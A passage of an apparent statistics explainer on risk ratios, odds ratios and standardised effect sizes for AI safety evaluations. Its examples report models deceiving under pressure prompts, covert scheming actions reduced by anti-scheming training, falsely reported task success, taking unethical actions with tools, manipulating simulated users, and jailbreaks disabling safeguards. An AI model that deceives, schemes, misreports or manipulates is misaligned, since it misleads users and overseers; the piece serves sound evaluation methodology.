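Researchers in other fields arrived at the same idea independently. In 1925 the entomologist W. S. Abbott proposed a formula for insect sprays that matches Sheps's rule for harmful interventions. If 20% of unsprayed insects die and 60% of sprayed ones do, then by his formula the spray killed half of those that would have lived without it. Psychologists later used an equivalent model to explain how people transfer causal knowledge from one situation to another.

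The choice matters most for side effects. Huitfeldt and colleagues discuss a Covid-19 vaccine that an Israeli study linked to myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, with a risk ratio of 3.2. A doctor who applied that ratio to a patient with a baseline risk of 1% would predict a risk of 3.2% after vaccination and might advise against it. Using the survival ratio from the same study, 0.999973, the doctor would predict a risk of 1.0027%. The second prediction is more believable if the vaccine triggers myocarditis in a few susceptible people rather than multiplying each patient's existing risk.

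### The assumptions behind a stable ratio

Huitfeldt and colleagues describe the conditions for stability with a model of "switches", hidden characteristics that determine whether an intervention affects a particular person. One switch might be a gene that makes penicillin cause an allergic reaction. In every group where 2% of people carry the gene, penicillin causes a reaction in 2% of those who would not otherwise have had one.

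The result also depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that the switch is independent of the baseline risk, which would be false if people prone to allergies in general were also more likely to carry the gene. The second is that the intervention doesn't cause the outcome in some people while preventing it in others. Huitfeldt and colleagues note that the ratio may still be roughly stable if very few people respond in the opposite direction from the rest.

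A filter that checks a model's finished replies nearly meets these assumptions. It can only withhold harmful replies, so it works in one direction, and evaluators can measure q by running stored harmful replies through it. Independence is harder to guarantee. Suppose the filter catches 80% of harmful replies to plain requests, where the baseline is 2%, but only 10% of harmful replies to disguised requests, where the baseline is 40%. The disguise raises the baseline and weakens the filter, and the risk ratio rises from 0.2 to 0.9.

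Safety training changes how the model writes every reply, so neither assumption holds by construction. Training might prevent most of the old failures but also create new ones. Colnet and colleagues give a general formula that allows for both effects. If training prevents 90% of the failures that would have occurred and causes failures in 1% of the trials that would have been safe, then

p1 = 0.10 × p0 + 0.01 × (1 − p0)

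At a baseline of 20%, the rate falls to 2.8%, a relative reduction of 86%. At a baseline of 1%, it rises slightly, to 1.09%. A developer that tested the training only on prompts chosen to provoke failures would see a large improvement, but the training could still make the model slightly worse in ordinary use. The developer could not detect this from the two overall rates in one test, because many combinations of prevented and newly caused failures produce the same two rates.

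The direction of the effect is also not always enough to choose the ratio. Huitfeldt lists four ways a switch can work, and Sheps's rule fits only two of them. The table shows all four as changes to an AI model.

| What the change does | Effect on the harm rate | Ratio that stays constant |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks a fixed share of failures | Lowers it | Risk ratio |
| Adds an independent cause of failure | Raises it | Safe-response ratio |
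| Removes an independent cause of failure | Lowers it | Safe-response ratio |
| Disables a block on a fixed share of failures | Raises it | Risk ratio |

Huitfeldt argues that the last two are rare in medicine, and suggests an evolutionary reason. Our ancestors had no penicillin, so a gene that matters only in people who take it could survive unaffected by natural selection. A gene that prevented every allergic reaction in people who did not take penicillin would have spread to everyone long ago, so it could not explain why patients differ.

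Nothing similar keeps the rule reliable when developers apply it to AI models. Developers often remove a cause of failure that they introduced themselves. Suppose a badly worded system prompt makes a model falsely report success in 10% of trials, independently of its other failures. Correcting the wording lowers the failure rate from 10.9% to 1% on easy tasks, a reduction of 91%, but only from 55% to 50% on hard ones, a reduction of 9%. The safe-response ratio is 1.11 in both cases. Or suppose a jailbreak disables a safeguard that was blocking 90% of harmful replies. The rate of harmful replies becomes ten times as high, whether the baseline is 0.5% or 5%. For this kind of attack the risk ratio is the right measure, even though the attack raises the risk.

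A pressure prompt could work in either of these ways. In the GPT-5 log test, the stronger wording of the goal raised deception from 3.4% to 21%. If the wording added an independent motive to deceive, b is about 0.18, and the same wording would raise a baseline of 10% to about 26%. If it disabled a restraint that had been blocking most deception, it would raise the 10% baseline about sixfold, to 62%. Both explanations fit the two published rates, so an evaluator could distinguish them only by repeating the test at another baseline. A constant ratio can't be taken for granted, since the anti-scheming training produced reductions of 97% and 55% on two different evaluations.

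### Comparison with a reference in AI governance

AI developers make a related argument when they assess catastrophic risks. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, distinguish absolute risk, the total amount of risk, from marginal risk, the difference from some baseline. They consider marginal risk generally easier to measure, because catastrophes are rare, depend on context and leave little evidence for estimating their probability. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MARIA*, argue similarly that when an organisation wants to replace an existing process with an AI system, comparing the two can be practical even if nobody knows how often the existing process goes wrong.

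"Relative" here means compared with another model or with a world without AI, and does not imply a ratio. Marginal risk is calculated by subtraction, so medical statisticians would call it an absolute difference. The argument is a good reason to compare a model with a baseline, but not in itself a reason to divide one rate by the other.

Relative reductions have an advantage over absolute differences when the link between test results and real harm is unknown. Suppose a share k of a model's harmful replies leads to real harm, and k could be anything from one in ten to one in a million. If the old and new models give harmful replies at rates p0 and p1, the rates of real harm are k × p0 and k × p1. k cancels out of their ratio but not out of their difference, so a fall from 2% to 1% on the test halves the harm whatever k is. This works only if k is the same for both models. If the new model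 is more capable, its harmful replies may be more useful to an attacker, and the ratio from the test would then make it look safer than it is.

The result also depends on which reference is used. Williams and colleagues list human performance, the models available in an earlier year, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model as possible references. As of October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred to competitors' models in them. OpenAI's framework, for example, allowed the company to relax its safeguards if a rival released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that doing so did not meaningfully increase overall risk. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reported that Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline when assessing risk before safeguards.

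Comparing each model only with its predecessor can hide a large cumulative increase in risk. If each of ten successive models raises a risk by 10%, the risk ends up 2.6 times as high. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep", but also warns that a fixed baseline could handicap careful developers while others proceed with weaker safeguards. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers' policies were inconsistent about whether the reference included existing AI models, and recommended that they specify it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts this with mature safety-critical industries, most of which judge whether a system meets predefined criteria against a stable baseline. A stable baseline would also help with behavioural evaluations, since a rate can be 50% lower than the previous model's and still be well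 above that of the model before it.

### Zero baselines and the choice of outcome

The risk ratio is undefined when the baseline rate is zero, because it divides by p0. This matters little for a mitigation, since a test without failures leaves nothing to block, but it is more serious for a manipulation. If a model never deceives under neutral instructions but does so in 6% of trials under pressure, the change is important, yet the risk ratio is undefined. Sheps's rule avoids the problem by using the safe-response ratio, which is 0.94 here. When no failures are observed in a few dozen trials, the true rate may still be slightly above zero, and ratios based on so few failures are very imprecise.

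Critics also object that the size of a relative effect depends on which outcome the analyst counts. In the stroke data, the number of strokes fell by 40% in both groups, but the number of patients without a stroke rose by 10% in the moderate-risk group and by only 0.6% in the mild-risk group. The treatment therefore looks about sixteen times as effective in the moderate-risk group when the analyst counts patients without a stroke.

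Sheps answers that the better count is the one whose denominator is the people the intervention could affect. This is a strong reply when researchers understand how the intervention works. For most safety training they don't, so the choice of outcome is partly a guess, and a developer can choose whichever outcome gives the more flattering percentage.

Using the rule in published results would also create a new imbalance. When failures are rare, the relative loss of safe responses almost equals the absolute difference, so researchers would in effect report benefits in relative terms and harms in absolute terms. Huitfeldt and colleagues defend that combination for predicting a patient's risks. Alonso-Coello and colleagues call it "mismatched framing" when it appears in reported results, because relative figures usually look larger. The two positions are compatible if researchers use the rule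 to predict the rates at a new baseline and then publish those rates.

The imbalance appears when a developer withdraws an update. If the update had lowered the failure rate from 2% to 1%, Sheps's rule gives a 50% reduction in failures. Withdrawing it returns the rate to 2%, and the rule gives a 1% loss of safe responses. A table that followed the rule would make the improvement look about fifty times as large as its reversal.

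## The case for odds ratios

An update that lowers a failure rate from 2% to 1% has an odds ratio of 0.495, and withdrawing it has the reciprocal, 2.02. Counting safe responses instead of failures also inverts the ratio, so an evaluator who reports odds ratios can count either outcome without needing Sheps's rule or a theory of how the update works to choose between them.

A constant odds ratio also never predicts an impossible rate. Huitfeldt and colleagues give the formula for applying one to a new baseline:

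p1 = (p0 × odds ratio) / (1 − p0 + p0 × odds ratio)

A failure rate predicted from an odds ratio always lies between 0 and 100%, because the formula's numerator is one part of its denominator. The independent trigger that raised a 1% failure rate to 10.9% had a risk ratio of 10.9, which predicts an impossible 545% at a baseline of 50%. Its odds ratio of 12.1 predicts 92%, which is possible but still far above the true rate of 55%.

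Odds ratios can also be estimated when the failure rates are unknown. Suppose a company wants to know whether giving its model tools makes failures more likely. It collects 200 conversations in which the model failed and 200 in which it didn't, and finds that the model had tools in 120 of the failures and 40 of the others. The odds ratio is (120/80) / (40/160) = 6. The company can't estimate the failure rate from this sample, because it chose to make half the conversations failures. But oversampling failures multiplies the odds of failure by the same factor with and without tools, so the factor cancels in the ratio. Medical researchers use the same method, called a case-control study, for rare diseases.

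The way language models choose words provides another argument for odds ratios. A model gives each possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score, and the odds of choosing a token are proportional to e raised to its score. Adding a fixed amount to one token's score therefore multiplies its odds by a fixed factor, whatever its starting probability. If a refusal depended only on the first token, and training raised that token's score equally on every prompt, the odds ratio would be the same on every prompt. Real behaviours depend on many tokens, and training seldom acts so evenly, so this is a reason to try the odds scale but not evidence that it fits.

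### Logistic regression

Most researchers who report odds ratios do so because they have fitted a logistic regression, which models the logarithm of the odds:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × condition

Here the condition is 0 before the change and 1 after it, and e raised to the power b is the odds ratio. Log-odds can take any value, so an evaluator can add terms for the model, the prompt or the grader and the predicted rate will still fall between 0 and 1.

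Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, used such a regression to test whether OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Instant answers differently on the ChatGPT website and through the API, the interface that other programs use. One of their two benchmarks was a sample of 203 questions from SafetyBench, a multiple-choice safety test. They put each question to the model three times in each condition. For the comparison without web search, the regression amounts to

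log(p_i / (1 − p_i)) = a + b × chat + u_i

where p_i is the probability of a correct answer to question i, and chat is 1 for the website and 0 for the API. The last term, u_i, is the easiness of question i. The regression assumes that these values follow a normal distribution and estimates how widely they spread, which statisticians call a random intercept. Without it, three answers to one question would count as if they came from three different questions. Responses to one prompt can be closely related: *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) estimated a correlation of 0.45 between responses to the same harmful prompt, in data pooled over several models and languages. Encarnación and colleagues found an odds ratio of 0.53 for a correct answer on the website, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.92.

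Other evaluations adjust for more variables. *Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) gave 30 models workplace tools and asked them to do something clearly unethical, such as filtering out job applicants by sex. It varied the language, the social pressure in the request and whether the system prompt told the model to refuse harmful requests. The regression had terms for these three factors, the type of ethical violation and each model. Leaving out the instruction to refuse multiplied the odds of a harmful action by 11.5.

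The regression can also include a term for the grader. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) uses simulated data in which a person and an automated grader both score answers from two models. Terms for grader and model distinguish low scores due to a strict grader from low scores due to a weak model, and an interaction between the two terms can show whether a grader favours its own model's answers. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to repeated answers within questions, questions within topics and topics within domains. Each group's estimate also draws on data from the other groups, which helps when an evaluation has fewer than 20 observations.

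These methods are still uncommon in AI evaluation. *New Report*, a 2026 announcement from NIST, the US standards agency, recommends them as one promising approach. In NIST's tests on 22 models, they gave narrower confidence intervals than simple averages but required more assumptions about the data.

The evaluator assumes that the odds ratio is the same for every model unless they add terms that let it vary. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* also reports language effects for each model, because its pooled odds ratios for language averaged opposite effects in different models. Zero counts are another difficulty. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 took no harmful actions in *Lumen-bench*, and the regression had to leave them out because the logarithm of zero odds is not finite. The odds ratio of 11.5 therefore describes only the 27 models that sometimes took harmful actions.

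### Why odds ratios do not average

The main technical objection is that an odds ratio for a whole test suite need not be an average of the odds ratios for its parts. Suppose a suite has two equally large families of prompts, and training has the same odds ratio in both:

| Prompts | Harm rate before | Harm rate after | Odds ratio | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard family | 80% | 50% | 0.25 | 30.0 points |
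| Easy family | 20% | 5.9% | 0.25 | 14.1 points |
| Both together | 50% | 27.9% | 0.39 | 22.1 points |

The pooled odds ratio of 0.39 cannot be a weighted average of the two families' odds ratios, which are both 0.25. This is not a fault in the experiment, since the families are the same size before and after. The pooled absolute difference of 22.1 percentage points is, as one would hope, the average of the families' differences, 30.0 and 14.1, apart from rounding.

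Statisticians call a measure collapsible if its overall value is always a weighted average of the subgroup values. Huitfeldt and colleagues explain that a measure has this property if the formula that turns a baseline into a new rate is a straight line. Subtracting 10 points and halving both give straight lines, so applying either effect to the average baseline gives the average of the new rates. The odds-ratio formula is a curve, so applying an odds ratio of 0.25 to the average baseline of 50% gives 20%, below the actual average of 27.9% across the two families.

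The size of the gap depends on how much the prompts differ, and in real evaluations it can be large. GPT-5.3 Instant answered 88.5% of the SafetyBench questions correctly through the API and 85.9% on the website. The odds ratio between those two percentages is 0.79, much closer to 1 than the 0.53 from the regression. The model gave the same answer all three times on 94% of questions through the API and 88% on the website, so on most questions its probability of being correct was probably close to 0 or 1. An odds ratio of 0.53 barely changes such probabilities. It lowers a 99% chance of a correct answer to 98.1%, but a 50% chance to 35%.

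The same thing happened in *Lumen-bench*. Without the ethical instructions, the overall rate of harmful actions rose from 2.76% to 13.64%. That is an odds ratio of 5.6, about half the 11.5 from the regression. Leaving out the three models with no harmful actions explains almost none of the gap, because the overall odds ratio for the other 27 is also 5.6. The gap is probably there because the models differ so widely, with harm rates from 0.05% to 46%.

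Defenders of the odds ratio can correctly reply that 0.25 is the effect on a given kind of prompt, while 0.39 is the effect on this particular mixture of prompts. An evaluator who wants to predict results for another mixture should start from 0.25. But two evaluators who tested the same model on the same prompts could publish different odds ratios because only one of them included prompt terms in the analysis. That evaluator would usually report the larger effect. The spread of difficulty also matters. NIST describes two benchmark tasks on which a set of models averaged about 83%, but one task had more variation between questions. The same odds ratio on every question would change the average less on that task.

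### Odds read as probabilities

Few people think in odds, so readers tend to take an odds ratio of 0.5 to mean "half as likely". That is nearly right for rare behaviour and wrong for common behaviour:

| Harm rate before | Harm rate after, odds ratio 0.5 | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.50% | 0.50 |
| 10% | 5.3% | 0.53 |
| 50% | 33.3% | 0.67 |
| 90% | 81.8% | 0.91 |

Researchers also mistake odds ratios for risk ratios. Encarnación and colleagues reported an odds ratio of 0.53 and wrote that website responses were "roughly half as likely as API responses to be correct" on the same prompt. The API's accuracy was 88.5%, and half of that would be about 44%, but the website's accuracy was 85.9%, or 0.97 times the API's. The error can also occur when the outcome is fairly rare, as harmful actions were in *Lumen-bench*. The risk ratio there was 4.9, but anyone who took the adjusted odds ratio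 for a risk ratio would think the increase was more than twice as large.

This error has reached the public in accounts of research on AI persuasion. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, had 820 people debate either another person or OpenAI's GPT-4, and asked them before and after how far they agreed with the proposition. When GPT-4 knew basic facts about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation, the odds that the opponent moved towards its side were 81.7% higher than in debates between people. EPFL's *AI's new power of persuasion*, from the researchers' own university, correctly reported "81.7% higher odds". The University of Groningen's *The persuasion engine*, a teaching page, misreported the result as participants being "81.7% more likely" to increase their agreement.

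The abstract of the published version, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, reports that the odds were 81.2% higher and that, in pairs where one side was more persuasive, GPT-4 with personal information was that side 64.4% of the time. These figures agree, since odds of 1.812 to 1 are a probability of 1.812 / 2.812 = 64.4%. That is 29% more often than the 50% expected if the two sides were evenly matched. An 81.2% increase in probability would have raised the figure from 50% to 91%.

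Giving the probability did not prevent every mistake. Scimex's news summary, *Could ChatGPT be more persuasive than people?*, called GPT-4 "64.4% more persuasive" than human opponents, misreporting a share of debates as a relative increase.

### The dispute over portability

Epidemiologists disagree about whether the odds ratio carries over to new baselines better than the risk ratio. Doi and co-authors (2020, 2022) argue that it does, and Xiao and co-authors (2021, 2022) dispute this. Colnet and colleagues cite both sides.

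The clearest mathematical argument for Doi's side is that the baseline limits the risk ratio. At a baseline of 50% the risk ratio cannot exceed 2, and at 80% it cannot exceed 1.25, so a tripling observed at a low baseline cannot recur at a high one. An odds ratio of 3 is possible at any baseline strictly between 0% and 100%.

This shows that a large risk ratio cannot stay constant across baselines, but it does not show that the odds ratio does. A filter that blocks half of all failures has a risk ratio of 0.5 at every baseline, while its odds ratio falls from 0.50 at a baseline of 1% to 0.17 at a baseline of 80%. The limit also applies only to increases, because multiplying a rate by less than 1 always gives a valid rate. For increases, Sheps's rule uses the safe-response ratio, which also gives valid rates, so the odds ratio is not the only way to avoid impossible predictions.

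None of the four kinds of switch that Huitfeldt and colleagues describe keeps the odds ratio constant. Large surveys of medical trials by Rhodes and colleagues and by Zhao and colleagues found odds ratios and risk ratios about equally consistent, so they don't support Doi's side either. The critics seem to be right that portability is not a general property of the odds ratio.

Assuming a constant odds ratio may still be a sensible guess when nobody knows the mechanism. The stronger wording in the GPT-5 log test had an odds ratio of 7.6, which predicts a rate of 46% at a baseline of 10%. This is between the 26% expected if the wording added an independent motive and the 62% expected if it disabled a restraint.

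### Converting back to rates

Many of these difficulties come from reporting the odds ratio, not from the regression behind it. An evaluator can fit the regression on the log-odds scale, use it to predict the rate for every prompt in both conditions, and average the predictions within each condition. The evaluator can then calculate the difference or risk ratio from the two averages. In the example with two families, the averages are 50% and 27.9%, a fall of 22.1 percentage points.

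The evaluator can also use the same regression to predict the effect for a different mixture of prompts. If only a tenth of the prompts in use were hard, the predicted fall would be from 26% to 10.3%, or 15.7 percentage points, provided that the odds ratio of 0.25 still held.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) calculated risk ratios from simulated results in a trial that compared novices with access to a language model against novices with access to the internet. The researchers fitted a hierarchical regression with terms for each participant's skill, then simulated results for every participant and task. A simpler option is to publish the raw rates beside the regression, as *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) did for a test with 20 runs per medical case.

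Some conversions use a single reference prompt instead of the whole suite. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compares AI and human reviews of scientific papers, gives a formula that converts the log-odds to a probability with and without the effect, then subtracts one probability from the other. The result applies to a paper of average difficulty and can differ from the average change over all papers. In the example with two families, the average log-odds before training correspond to a harm rate of 50%. An odds ratio of 0.25 lowers that to 20%, a fall of 30 points, but the harm rate for the whole suite falls by only 22.1 points.

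## The case for standardised effect sizes

Odds ratios, risk ratios and absolute differences start from a yes-or-no judgement, but many evaluations produce a score instead. In *In-Context Neurofeedback*, Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can control their own internal activity. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to estimate the probability that a sentence is positive. They multiplied this probability by 100 and gave the result to the model as a score to maximise. Points on such a scale don't represent a number of things a reader could count, so they used effect sizes to judge how much the scores changed in practice. They found the effects small and inconsistent across models and datasets.

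Percentage changes depend on how a rating scale is numbered, because most rating scales have no true zero. If training lowers the average flattery score from 4 to 2 on a scale from 1 to 5, the reduction is 50%. If the same five levels were numbered 0 to 4, the score would fall from 3 to 1, a reduction of 67%. The standardised mean difference is the same in both cases, because it divides the change in the average by the standard deviation of the scores, and renumbering the levels this way alters neither.

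Evaluators also need to compare results on scales of different lengths. Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, used simulated patients to train a Google model to interview psychiatric patients. Psychiatrists rated the model's list of possible diagnoses for appropriateness from 1 to 5 and for comprehensiveness from 1 to 4. Training raised the average appropriateness rating from 2.82 to 3.73 and the average comprehensiveness rating from 1.88 to 2.80. Both gains are about 0.9 points, but a point is a quarter of the range on the appropriateness scale and a third of the range on the comprehensiveness scale.

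### From raw scores to an interval

Cohen's d expresses the difference between two means in standard deviations. With M0 and M1 for the mean scores before and after a change, s0 and s1 for their standard deviations, and n0 and n1 for the numbers of responses:

d = (M0 − M1) / s_pooled

s_pooled = √{[(n0 − 1) × s0² + (n1 − 1) × s1²] / (n0 + n1 − 2)}

Suppose a grader rates flattery from 1 to 10 in 20 responses from a model before training and 20 after, each to a different prompt. The mean falls from 5.8 to 4.3, and the standard deviations are 2.2 before and 1.8 after. The pooled standard deviation is 2.01, so d = 1.5 / 2.01 = 0.75.

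In small samples, d overestimates the true effect on average. The statistician Larry Hedges proposed a correction in 1981:

g = d × [1 − 3 / (4 × (n0 + n1 − 2) − 1)]

Here it lowers 0.75 to 0.73. With five responses per condition, it would remove about 10% of the estimate, and with 400, it would remove less than 0.1%.

In 1976 Gene Glass suggested dividing the difference in means by the control group's standard deviation alone. In the example, this gives 1.5 / 2.2 = 0.68. His version suits a developer who compares several training methods with one original model, because two methods that lower the mean equally get the same effect size, even if one also makes the scores more uniform. The pooled version is more precise when the true spreads are equal.

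The standard error of d is approximately

SE = √[(n0 + n1) / (n0 × n1) + d² / (2 × (n0 + n1))]

The standardised effect size for the flattery scores is 0.75, with a standard error of 0.33 and a 95% confidence interval of about 0.11 to 1.39. Twenty responses per condition are enough to suggest that training reduced flattery, but not to show whether the effect was slight or very large.

The standard error also lets an analyst pool studies. Suppose another team scores flattery from 0 to 100 and finds a d of 0.40 with a standard error of 0.15. Weighting each result by 1 / SE² gives the second study almost five times the weight of the first, and the pooled d is 0.46, with an interval from 0.19 to 0.73. The raw scores can't be pooled this way because they are on different scales. Pooling is the best argument for standardised measures, but it assumes that one standard deviation represents about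 the same amount of flattery in both studies. Even if both teams used the same scale and training lowered the mean by 1.5 points in each study, d would be 1.0 in a study with a standard deviation of 1.5 and 0.5 in one where more varied prompts raised it to 3.

### Models compared with people

Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines*, used d to compare gender stereotypes in models with gender differences in people's self-reports. They told six models that they had decided to hire a candidate, gave only the candidate's sex, and asked them to rate the candidate on a 100-item personality questionnaire. They ran each model 400 times for each sex in English, Korean, Chinese and Japanese.

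The largest effect was for Emotionality, a trait that covers fearfulness, anxiety, dependence and sentimentality, when Claude Opus 4.5 answered in Korean. It gave women an average of 3.224 and men 2.813 on a scale from 1 to 5, with standard deviations of 0.206 and 0.196. Choi and colleagues divided by the simple average of the two standard deviations, which is almost identical to the pooled value here:

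d = (3.224 − 2.813) / 0.201 = 2.04

The standard-error formula gives an interval from 1.87 to 2.21. Choi and colleagues instead resampled their data 2,000 times and got 1.88 to 2.21.

In an earlier survey of how people describe themselves, Korean women and men differed on the same trait with a d of 0.41, so the model's d was five times as large. The survey's d values ranged from 0.41 to 1.19 across its 48 countries, while those for the 24 combinations of model and language ranged from 0.06, for HyperCLOVA X in English, to 2.04.

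This gives readers a reference point that a bare score lacks, but "five times" applies only to the standardised difference. The human standard deviation measures how much people differ from one another, while the model's measures how much its ratings of one unnamed candidate vary between runs. That variation also depends on sampling settings and averaging. If, for example, Korean respondents had a standard deviation of 0.5 points, their d of 0.41 would be a gap of about 0.2 points. Claude's gap of 0.41 points would then be twice as large as theirs instead of five times. Choi and colleagues compare only the magnitudes, because rating a stranger and describing oneself are different tasks.

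The denominator also affects the order of the results. Claude's d was lower in Japanese, at 1.72, than in Korean, but the standard deviation in Japanese was 0.306. Multiplying the two gives a gap of 0.53 points between women and men, against 0.41 in Korean. The stereotype was therefore strongest in Korean by d, but stronger in Japanese on the questionnaire's own scale. Both sets of ratings use that scale, so they can be compared without standardising, and the gap in points measures more directly how differently the model rated women and men.

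### Overlap and Cohen's labels

If the scores in both conditions follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation, d determines how far the distributions overlap. It also determines the chance that a random response from the higher-scoring condition beats a random response from the other:

overlap = 2 × Φ(−d / 2)

chance of a higher score = Φ(d / √2)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x.

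| d | Cohen's label | Overlap | Chance that a random response from the higher condition scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 100% | 50% |
| 0.2 | Small | 92% | 56% |
| 0.5 | Medium | 80% | 64% |
| 0.8 | Large | 69% | 71% |
| 2.0 | None | 32% | 92% |

In the flattery example, a randomly chosen response from before training would score higher than one from after training about 70% of the time. For Claude's Emotionality ratings in Korean, the formula predicts that the rating for a woman will be higher in 93% of pairs. Choi and colleagues found that it was higher in 92.8% of their 400 runs, so the normal approximation worked well in this case. The percentage is easier to understand than "2.04 standard deviations", but it measures only how often one score is higher, not by how much.

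The labels "small", "medium" and "large" come from the psychologist Jacob Cohen, who offered them mainly to help researchers plan sample sizes. He warned that their meaning depends on the field, subject and research method, and recommended them only when researchers had no better basis for estimating an effect. The statistician Russell Lenth later objected that a researcher who simply plans for a "medium" effect will choose the same sample size however unreliable the measuring instrument is. A report for the US Department of Education proposed comparing each effect with those found in similar studies instead of using Cohen's labels.

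Cohen's labels can be especially misleading when only extreme scores are dangerous. Suppose a model's replies have normally distributed harm scores and the worst 1% are bad enough to cause damage. Adding 0.2 standard deviations to every score is a "small" effect, but it raises the share of dangerous replies from 1% to 1.7%, or about 7,000 more per million. That might matter more than a "large" effect (d = 0.8) on a politeness scale.

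In 1999, a task force of the American Psychological Association recommended that researchers usually prefer unstandardised differences to standardised ones when the units are meaningful in practice, such as cigarettes smoked per day. Failures per thousand conversations are a meaningful unit in this sense, unlike points on a flattery rubric.

### Paired prompts

Evaluators usually give both versions of a model the same prompts. They can then calculate the difference in score on each prompt and divide the mean of those differences by their standard deviation:

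d_z = mean difference / standard deviation of the differences

This removes variation that affects both versions equally. If some prompts invite flattery from any model, they raise both scores and leave the difference unchanged. When the two sets of scores have the same standard deviation and a correlation r across prompts, the two measures are related by

d_z = d / √[2 × (1 − r)]

They are equal when r is 0.5. With a higher correlation d_z is larger than d, and with a lower one it is smaller.

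d_z is the right measure for planning a test because it determines how many prompts an evaluator needs. An 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level requires roughly 7.8 / d_z² prompts, or about 32 for a d_z of 0.5. d_z also converts easily to the share of prompts on which the better version scores higher. If the differences are normally distributed, that share is Φ(d_z), which is 69% for a d_z of 0.5 and 79% for 0.8.

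Schmidgall and colleagues used this measure in their main test. Thirty-two psychiatrists played patients in 60 scenarios, each used for one conversation with the original model and one with the trained version. Fifteen other psychiatrists graded the transcripts without knowing which model had produced them. On an 18-item rubric of clinical skills, scored from 1 to 5, the mean rose from 2.32 to 3.04. The average paired gain, calculated before the means were rounded, was 0.73 points, with an interval from 0.49 to 0.96, and d_z was 0.77. With that d_z, one would expect the trained model to score higher in 78% of the pairs. It scored higher in 46 of the 57 pairs that were not tied, or 81%.

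The same d_z could correspond to quite different values of d:

| Correlation between the paired scores | d if d_z is 0.77 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.09 |
| 0.2 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 |
| 0.8 | 0.49 |

The correlation in this study was probably low, because no psychiatrist graded both transcripts of a pair. A strict grader could lower one score without lowering the other. If the correlation was low, d would be closer to 1 than to 0.77, and the same result would look larger only because the formula was different. A paper that reports a standardised effect for paired data should name the version it used, and an analyst who pools that effect with unpaired studies should first convert it to d.

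Schmidgall and colleagues also compared human and automated grading. Psychiatrists' grades gave a d_z of 0.71 on a composite that added ratings of the diagnoses to the clinical-skills rubric. An automated grader, another Google model that scored the same transcripts on its own rubric, gave a d_z of 1.48. The two scales had no common unit, so their raw scores couldn't be compared. But the higher d_z doesn't show that the automated grader measured twice as much improvement. As Schmidgall and colleagues explain, d_z divides each grader's average gain by the variability of that grader's paired differences. Psychiatrists differ in strictness, and using a single automated grader removes that source of variability, which would raise d_z even if the underlying improvement were the same.

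When simulated patients replaced the psychiatrists who had played patients, the automated grader's d_z rose further, by about 40% to 2.11. The scale stayed the same, so the raw gains are comparable. They rose by about 60%, from 0.21 to 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1. Simulated patients made the training look more effective by both measures, but the rise in d_z also reflects a change in variability.

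Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) used d_z in a study of manipulation, *CogManip*. They gave 13 models a hidden goal, such as steering a user's purchase, in each of 1,000 scenarios, and had each model talk with a simulated user for four turns. GPT-4o then scored each conversation from 0 to 10 on each of 15 manipulation strategies, including false urgency, emotional blackmail and invented facts, so the total could range from 0 to 150.

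Four models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2, averaged more than 30 points. When Yue and colleagues compared each of them with each of the other nine, all 36 differences were statistically significant. Yue and colleagues classed every effect size as at least medium, and 28 were large, with a d_z of 0.8 or more. With 1,000 shared scenarios, even small differences can be statistically significant, so the effect sizes add useful evidence that the four models differ substantially from the other nine on this test.

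However, Yue and colleagues applied Cohen's thresholds for d to d_z. If two models' scores had a correlation of 0.8 across scenarios, a d of only 0.51 would give a d_z of 0.8 and count as large. At a correlation of 0.2, d would have to be 1.01 to give the same d_z. A "large" d_z therefore means that one model scored higher in about four scenarios out of five, but doesn't by itself show how much more manipulative it was.

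Standardising was more clearly necessary when Yue and colleagues checked GPT-4o's scores against those of 14 human annotators. GPT-4o's totals mostly fell between 20 and 40, while some annotators' ranged from 0 to 120. Yue and colleagues rescaled each rater's scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The rescaled human and GPT-4o scores had a correlation of 0.46, which is only moderate agreement, so a precise d_z for GPT-4o's scores is a less precise measure of what people would call manipulation.

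### Several effects from one pair of rates

Analysts sometimes need to pool a study that used a rubric and one that counted failures. They must then turn the second study's two failure rates into a standardised effect, and there are at least three common ways to do it.

The direct method codes each failure as 1 and each safe trial as 0, and calculates d from those numbers. The standard deviation of such data is √[p × (1 − p)]. For equally large groups, ignoring a tiny sample-size adjustment:

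d = (p0 − p1) / √{[p0 × (1 − p0) + p1 × (1 − p1)] / 2}

For o3's covert actions, which the anti-scheming training reduced from 13% to 0.4%, this is 0.126 / 0.242 = 0.52.

Cohen's h first transforms each rate and then subtracts:

h = 2 × arcsin(√p0) − 2 × arcsin(√p1)

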